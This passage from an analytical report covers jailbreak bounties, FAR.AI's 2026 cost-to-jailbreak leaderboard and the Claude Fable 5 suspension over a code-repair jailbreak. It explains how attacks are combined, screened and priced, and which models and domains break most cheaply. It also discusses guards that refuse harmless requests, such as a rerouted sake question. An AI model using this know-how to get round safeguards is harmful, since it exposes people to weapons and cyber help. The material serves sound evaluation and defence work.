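| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The computation figures are relative to the first design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computation the main model needs, measured on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% rate in the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, which is the rate the researchers found for their own version of the old design. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

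The first two rows suggest that reading the question and answer together halved the rate of serious findings, but they contain only 13 and 2 findings. If both designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives 8 findings in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the old design would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for the approach as a whole than for any single step.

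These calculations depend on the findings being independent and the tests being alike, but the tests differed slightly. The old guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much, because the earlier study found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. For the last two designs, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some questions. The higher top reward should produce more serious attacks, but the lower reward for partial success could reduce the number of reports of jailbreaks that answered six or seven questions.

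The time needed to find a jailbreak also suggests that the exchange classifier is an improvement on the old design. Four jailbreaks of the old design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. Only one jailbreak did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

No participant found such a jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The single high-risk finding took 30 hours.

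The results for the version with two exchange classifiers show how much a bounty can miss. No participant found a single jailbreak that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say who these experts were or how long they took, but they thank the British and American government testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions.

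Testing also revealed more faults outside the classifiers, like the one that had released text after a block. The researchers concluded that bugs in the surrounding service can act as effective jailbreaks, and recommended testing the system end to end.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a guard is of little use if it makes the model's answers worse. To measure this effect, Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer.

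| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

The questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. In the yield formula, such a disguise raises *m* but lowers *u*.

An attacker can make up for some of this loss by asking several times and comparing the answers, but the extra queries give the guards more chances to detect the attack. The loss most affects attackers without expert knowledge, the group developers worry about most, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. When Sharma and colleagues defined universal jailbreaks, they likewise argued that a non-expert needs information that is reliable as well as detailed.

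Disguised answers may also be easier to catch. The output guards in the 2025 study did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that the unfamiliar attacks damaged the model's answers enough to make them look suspicious.

A developer can't rely on this loss as a safeguard. It differed by almost 17 percentage points between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce the model's performance even less. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the question, the kind that exchange classifiers were designed to catch, so the loss from that kind is unknown. A test of difficult reasoning may also exaggerate the loss for someone who only wants the model to recall a fact. A more capable model may handle the same disguise more easily, as with the eleventh channel in the worked example.

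### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological risks, with narrower rules.

| | GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Ongoing programme, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Five, on biology | A preset biosafety challenge |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Participants | Invited or vetted | Invited or vetted | Selected from applicants |
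| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered its top reward for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts could earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) replaced that second prize with smaller, discretionary awards for partial success and limited testing to Codex Desktop, a coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, doubled the top reward and added GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 has been the only model covered since the GPT-5.5 test ended on 27 July.

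The more questions a test has, the harder it is for a jailbreak to count as universal. If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would pass a five-question test 33% of the time, an eight-question test 17% and a ten-question test 11%. OpenAI's test has five questions, so it is easier in this respect than Anthropic's, which has eight or ten. But OpenAI's test is harder in other ways, because the jailbreak must not trigger moderation and must be a single prompt, while Anthropic's definition covers a whole prompting approach. Results from the two companies' bounties therefore can't be compared directly.

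Anthropic's papers also report the number of participants, their estimated hours and how many questions the best attacks got answered. OpenAI's announcements set out rules and rewards but no results, and participants can't publish results themselves because the confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. The findings may still improve later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, the company retests that model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, but outsiders can't check how well that works.

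### What bounties can and cannot show

A single confirmed success proves that a universal jailbreak exists, and the public challenge produced one in a week. When nobody succeeds, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on who tried, what they stood to gain and what they had to do.

A standard rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't occurred in *n* hours, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. By this rule, the 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's final system would mean that finding one takes at least about 580 hours of work on average. For the 4,720 hours of the first bounty, the figure is about 1,570 hours.

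The rule wrongly assumes that every attacker's hour is equally productive. AISI's experts needed only hours to break one well-protected system, and outside experts broke the version of Anthropic's guards that had withstood 569,000 bounty queries. An average over newcomers, hobbyists and specialists is a poor guide to how long the best specialist needs. Averaging over attackers is the same mistake as averaging over channels, because in both cases the maximum matters.

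Screening applicants makes this worse because the participants then differ from the people the guards are meant to stop. Anthropic screened for ethics as well as skill, which is sensible when a winning entry is a way to extract weapons information. OpenAI's vetting and confidentiality terms may also put off researchers who want to publish.

The rewards were modest for the work involved. Anthropic's $95,000 was about $20 per estimated hour of the first bounty, and most of those hours presumably went unpaid. A skilled tester could find better-paid work, and a state or criminal group might value a working jailbreak far above $15,000 or $50,000. Anthropic's later bounties at least corrected one weakness by paying extra for answers with 75% of the unguarded model's detail. FAR.AI's test addresses the separate question of what a search costs in dollars.

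Fixed questions make attempts comparable but cover only a small part of a subject. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have changed the result considerably. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. They also note that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves out tool results and other channels that matter when a model works as an agent.

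A bounty also doesn't test channels evenly. Participants choose channels where they expect to succeed, and the published totals don't show how many of the 4,720 hours went into images, rare languages or encodings. A channel without reported jailbreaks may be well protected, or it may have received little testing. A developer could check by counting the attempts on each channel in its own logs, then offer a separate reward for the neglected ones.

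## FAR.AI's 2026 test of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Participants in a bounty choose their own attacks, so bounty results for two companies are hard to compare. In June and July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI sent the same 1,500 attacks to the leading models of four companies and estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak for each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold.

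### 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch exact copies.

| Group | Techniques | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request |
| Augmentations | 21 | Add material meant to make the model more willing |
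| Transformations | 17 | Change the form of the text, such as its encoding or medium |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a prepared message after the first reply |

An attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. The augmentations alone can be combined in about two million ways, and the four groups together have more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All the attacks were static.

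The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, are technical questions that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

Sending every attack with every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

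| Stage | Requests per domain | Success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

The first stage took only 60,000 attempts per model. It should have discarded few good attacks, since an attack that succeeds 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing.

Three automatic graders checked whether a reply complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that all three had to agree because some newer models reply politely and at length but leave out anything dangerous, and a simpler grader would count such a reply as a success.

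### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, earlier xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Testing only plain requests would have shown little difference between these models. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. All four refused every request that stated a harmful purpose. According to Gleave, once a jailbreak was in place, stating the purpose made it barely harder to get an answer.

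The attacks also produced no universal jailbreak on the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, but that need not contradict this result, because a method can get a few answers and still fall far short of 75% of a domain.

### Why biology was harder

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI also recorded how often each service blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything, which roughly shows where each company had an input guard. The figures below are averages across the two sets of requests.

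| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI could evidently block dangerous requests at this point, but did so mainly for biology. Gleave says this is because the whole industry began with biology, where voluntary commitments were concentrated and harmful questions are easier to tell from harmless ones. Making chemical weapons overlaps much more with ordinary industry. AISI had seen a similar difference earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies said its testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

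Early blocking doesn't fully explain the results, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's service stopped only 1% of the plain chemical requests at this point, yet no attack was universal in the chemical domain, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have provided most of the protection. Grok 4.5's service stopped 39% of them and still had universal jailbreaks in that domain.

The automatic graders may also have missed some universal jailbreaks in biology. On 600 replies that humans also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. By the formula for imperfect judges given earlier, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to be measured at 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average, too low to count as universal.

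The graders probably miss fewer answers from very effective jailbreaks. They missed 27% of successes for explosives. At that rate, no explosives jailbreak should have been able to reach 75% either, yet random search found universal ones on both weaker models. The red-teamer's attacks also included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, though none on Grok 4.5. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the absence of biological jailbreaks is less certain than it looks.

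This problem matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. People read 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After checking disputed cases, they found no real jailbreak that the graders could have missed.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are each the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These averages imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average for a single domain can be lower. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5.

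An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and an average counts ten versions of the same idea as ten finds. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through the attacks in random order and stops at the first universal one. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker tests it on 103, a sample large enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

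*C* = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *r*.

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* the share of attacks that pass the short test, *V* the number of attacks in the pool, and *W* the number expected to pass both tests. The factor *r* is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they are near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the short test, 2% pass both, and *r* is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, the attacker goes through 50 attacks, and the cost is about $88. Without the short test, every attack would take 103 attempts and the cost would be $515.

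Screening saved a similar proportion in FAR.AI's estimates.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with short test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

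The two measures give different weakest domains for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as the weakest, at $24, but in the model's estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. The ranking of the four AI models is more reliable because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

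All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover the fees for using the models but not the work of building the tools or the cost of replacing banned accounts.

### A lower bound from finding nothing

If no attack succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace *W* with 3, following the rule of thumb that gave the minimum search times for Anthropic's bounties. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such combinations are universal, so an attacker would have to try more than about 330 on average to find one.

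The bound applies to the average attacker, so a lucky one may spend less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tried, for less than a third of the average cost.

The figure of $14,200 is also very rough. It is the same for every model and domain in which nothing worked, even though the formula includes the price of an attempt, which varies between companies. It is also the same with and without the short test, even though an attacker who screens would make far fewer attempts with attacks that nearly always fail. The figure means that a considerable search found nothing, but it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

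The bound also does not apply to someone who revises an attack after each refusal. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert red teaming. That would cost less than $14,200 unless the experts charged more than about $2,300 an hour. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. Gleave thinks a determined expert now needs weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's best-protected models.

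Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which compared 15 models, gives some idea of how much a fixed, single-message test can miss. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single messages and 24.7% with attacks spread over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 11.2%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than single messages, so a fixed test can also rank models wrongly.

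### What the expert added

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the 500 attacks the red-teamer chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer repeatedly used a small set of techniques that tend to help, while many of the random attacks made no difference or lowered the success rate.

Both searches tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain. The researchers ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains by average success rate, once for each search. The correlation between the rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective and did not uncover different ones.

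That conclusion follows partly from the test's design. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 techniques as the random search and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 core strategies, so they could not introduce new ideas. The correlation also compares domains, not techniques. It supports the narrower but still useful claim that a developer can learn which domains are weakest from a cheap random search, without hiring an expert. Someone free to invent attacks might find weaknesses that neither search could reach.

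### How far the jailbreaks carried over

Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain. Expert choice produced many more that worked in three or more domains, and Gleave says a few worked in four. He thinks people are still better than automated search at recognising a pattern that will work generally.

Of the 500 chosen attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weaker models, so at least 116 were universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. The red-teamer had not tailored the attacks to any model or domain, so more might have transferred with some adjustment. Some individual techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

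None of these attacks became universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a jailbreak transfers therefore depends on the second model's defences as well as on the attack, and one that works on two companies' models may fail against a third's.

### Trying another company's model

So far, this report has applied the weakest-link argument to the channels of one system. In its announcement, FAR.AI applies it to the whole market, because an attacker refused by one company can try another. If several models are capable enough for the task, the attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to break.

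With FAR.AI's averages, that cost is $58, the average for Grok 4.5. Raising only Grok 4.5's cost would increase it to $278, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while raising only Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even to $14,200, would leave it at $58. xAI and Google would both have to improve their models before the attacker's cost rose to the level of the other two companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI can't raise it by strengthening their own models. As in Varian's weakest-link case, the company with the least reason to invest determines how well everyone is protected.

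This holds only if the models can substitute for one another. If Claude Fable 5 could help with a cyberattack that Grok 4.5 could not, Grok's weak safeguards would be of little use to the attacker, and Anthropic's guards would still matter a great deal. FAR.AI measured whether replies were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker. The tests of disguised requests described earlier showed that a jailbreak can make answers much worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable, so they advise against relying on it.

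The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains, the scale gives zero to three points each for the capability gained, its scope, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak earns no points for capability if the attacker could get the same help from existing tools, including a less guarded model. This makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but if every company discounts its own flaw because a competitor has the same one, none of them has much reason to fix it.

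The leaderboard may not include the cheapest model to break, because FAR.AI left out open-weight models while it works out a fair standard for them. Anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's guards, and Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If an open model is good enough for a given attack, better guards at Google and SpaceXAI would do little to prevent that attack.

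Which provider is weakest can also depend on the channel. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker that also covers instructions hidden in outside content, such as web pages an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in that test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. FAR.AI tested an older Gemini model and only through a chat interface, so its ranking can't show which company defends best against attacks through tool results.

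### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that every frontier model should meet. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A model that fails is poorly protected, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

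The researchers argue that this is a fair demand because several companies already use defences that meet it and have described them publicly. They recommend five measures:

- monitoring the model's reasoning
- monitoring its internal activity
- filtering requests and answers independently
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreak techniques

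The filters should be able to read common encodings, structured data and text in images, and should consider the whole conversation. Testing combinations of techniques is important because, according to Gleave, almost none of them work alone.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models and domains to test more closely. A shared standard would also help when companies disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave says one developer dismissed a severe universal jailbreak as not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of result as a top priority.

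The test contains no harmless requests. This is a large omission because a service that refused every chemistry question would do perfectly in that domain. Claude Fable 5's result may partly reflect this kind of caution. Gleave says that when he asked how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to the less capable Opus. Anthropic's first bounty had the same weakness in a more extreme form. A limit on the false-positive rate would prevent developers from meeting the standard by blocking too much.

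Another limitation of FAR.AI's test is that it allowed only one transformation per attack, so a model could pass and still be weak against combinations. The researchers set this limit because models often can't read text that has been transformed several times. But Derner and Batistič found a gap in GPT-4.1 mini by combining two transformations, translating a request and then sending it as an image.

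Developers may also learn to pass the test without making their systems much safer. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems, so they can train their guards on the attacks FAR.AI used. FAR.AI can easily draw new combinations for the next test from the more than 100 million available, but it will also need new techniques.

### Replies and later models

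Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a reasonable objection to comparing raw counts, but every jailbreak counted got detailed answers to most of the requests in a dangerous domain. Anthropic said its result reflected sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

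A security vendor's separate index had the same models at the two extremes as FAR.AI's test. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45, the lowest of all. The older Grok 4.3 had scored 70, so SpaceXAI's new model was less secure, although it was more capable. FAR.AI's random search likewise found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

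These rankings can change quickly. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a later edition of the index, ranks Grok 4.7 High third with a score of 93. If FAR.AI's attacks also fail against that model, the provider that was cheapest to jailbreak in July will have closed most of its gap within a few releases.

OpenAI changed how two of its newer models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The statement isn't based on FAR.AI's test, so it gives no new cost estimate, but the regressions mean that GPT-5.6 Sol's result can't be assumed to hold for its successors.

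## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over one narrow gap

The bounties and FAR.AI's test looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. In June 2026, a much narrower jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The gap was in code repair, one of the most common uses of a language model, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous it was.

### Three days on the market

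Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked risky cybersecurity requests, and the service sent these to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Only Fable 5's safeguards therefore prevented the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

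On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

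Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the order followed a finding by Amazon researchers, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials. Anthropic described the researchers' method as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This account fits Willison's explanation of the order better than Hall's view that Pliny's posts prompted it.

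Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### The government's reasons

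The Commerce Department declined to comment on the order, so outsiders know its reasons mainly from Lutnick's letter and an unnamed official. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally.

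A senior administration official gave a different kind of reason, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This complaint is about how the company responded, and it could justify strong action even if the gap itself was small. Nobody outside the conversations can check it without a public record of them.

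Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The order could reflect new technical evidence, distrust of the company, or both.

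The export law was a poor fit for the problem. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers abroad use such models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. The order also restricted users by nationality, although an American could have used the jailbreak just as easily. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users.

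### Anthropic's case that the gap was minor

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

If this is right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from GPT-5.5 and the others, which stayed available. The suspension also took both suspended models away from people who defend software. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

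Anthropic also argued that its guards had been blocking more than necessary. It sets the blocking threshold low enough to stop many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

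The exploit demonstration does not clearly fit that category. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block. By that standard, Fable 5 did something its guards should have prevented, even if Haiku 4.5 could do the same. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's broadest argument was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. A rule that made any jailbreak grounds for recall would have that effect if every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic says. But a government could instead recall a model only if a jailbreak gives access to abilities that no other public model has. Under that test, the disagreement is about whether Amazon's method gave such access.

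### Why a narrow gap can be serious

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk domains. It cites the Fable 5 case, but the suspension only shows that the government was alarmed. Stronger reasons for the claim come from how software vulnerabilities work.

A jailbreak that gives only one kind of help can still work on many targets. If a method gets a model to find vulnerabilities in one program, an attacker may be able to repeat it on thousands of others, and may need only one good result. The argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks assumes the attacker needs help with every step of a long project, but an experienced attacker may need help only with finding a vulnerability.

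Amazon's examples also show only what the method produced on the code the researchers chose. The flaws in that code were fairly simple, so weaker models could find them too. On a program with a subtler flaw, the same method might have led Fable 5 to find something that only a model of its class could. Anthropic says the method did not expose any such ability, but the comparison it describes used the flaws in Amazon's report.

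Officials also had much less information on 12 June than two weeks later. A short suspension during an investigation can be reasonable even if the gap turns out to be minor. This argument weakens with each day of suspension, and it would have been stronger if the government had told Anthropic at the start what evidence it needed.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

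The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or say how the classifier performs against variations. The guard that Peng and colleagues retrained was less effective against unfamiliar attack variants than against known ones. If Anthropic's classifier has a similar weakness, an attacker who rewords the request would succeed more often, and an adaptive attacker might do better still.

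A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user may still get the information in Amazon's report. The fix therefore does little to stop people from finding the simple flaws that started the dispute. It mainly prevents users of this technique from drawing on Fable 5's greater ability, which matters most if the government was right to worry about subtler flaws.

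Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no false-positive rate. Without one, outsiders can't judge whether the fix justifies the disruption to honest programmers. Part of the improvement may come from recognising the technique better, and part from blocking more code repair.

### Why code repair is harder to guard than a rare encoding

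Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
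| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a simple or known vulnerability | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. A request to read some code and fix its flaws could belong to any of the last three categories. The same request is benign if the code contains only a simple mistake, but high-risk if it contains a vulnerability that only the most capable models can find. The input guard would have to determine how difficult the flaw is before the main model has looked for it. The right category also changes over time, because a vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find today may be easy for other models to find next year.

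Anthropic's exchange classifiers read the question and answer together, but this helps less here than it does with a disguised request. The same answer can serve a defender or an attacker, because a correct repair shows where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. An output guard can detect working exploit code, but it can't predict how someone will use a repair, which depends on who is asking and whether they are responsible for the software.

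The developer's task is clearer when the encoding is rare. The guard can decode the message and check it like any other. If that is impractical, the developer can block the encoding, since few honest users need it.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day. A thousand use a rare encoding, and 300,000 ask for help with code, 30 of which come from attackers. Blocking the encoding entirely would affect at most 1,000 harmless requests. Suppose also that a guard catches 99% of the attackers' coding requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other coding requests. It would stop about 30 harmful requests and about 3,000 harmless ones. Even this accurate guard would block about three times as many harmless requests as a complete ban on the encoding, and 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

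An attacker who asks for a code repair also loses no answer quality. Disguising a request can make the answers much worse, as the tests on Claude Opus 4 showed, but a request to repair code needs no disguise, and programming is one of the things developers train their models to do best. The model's comprehension *u* in the yield formula therefore stays close to its maximum, and the yield depends almost entirely on the guard's miss rate *m*.

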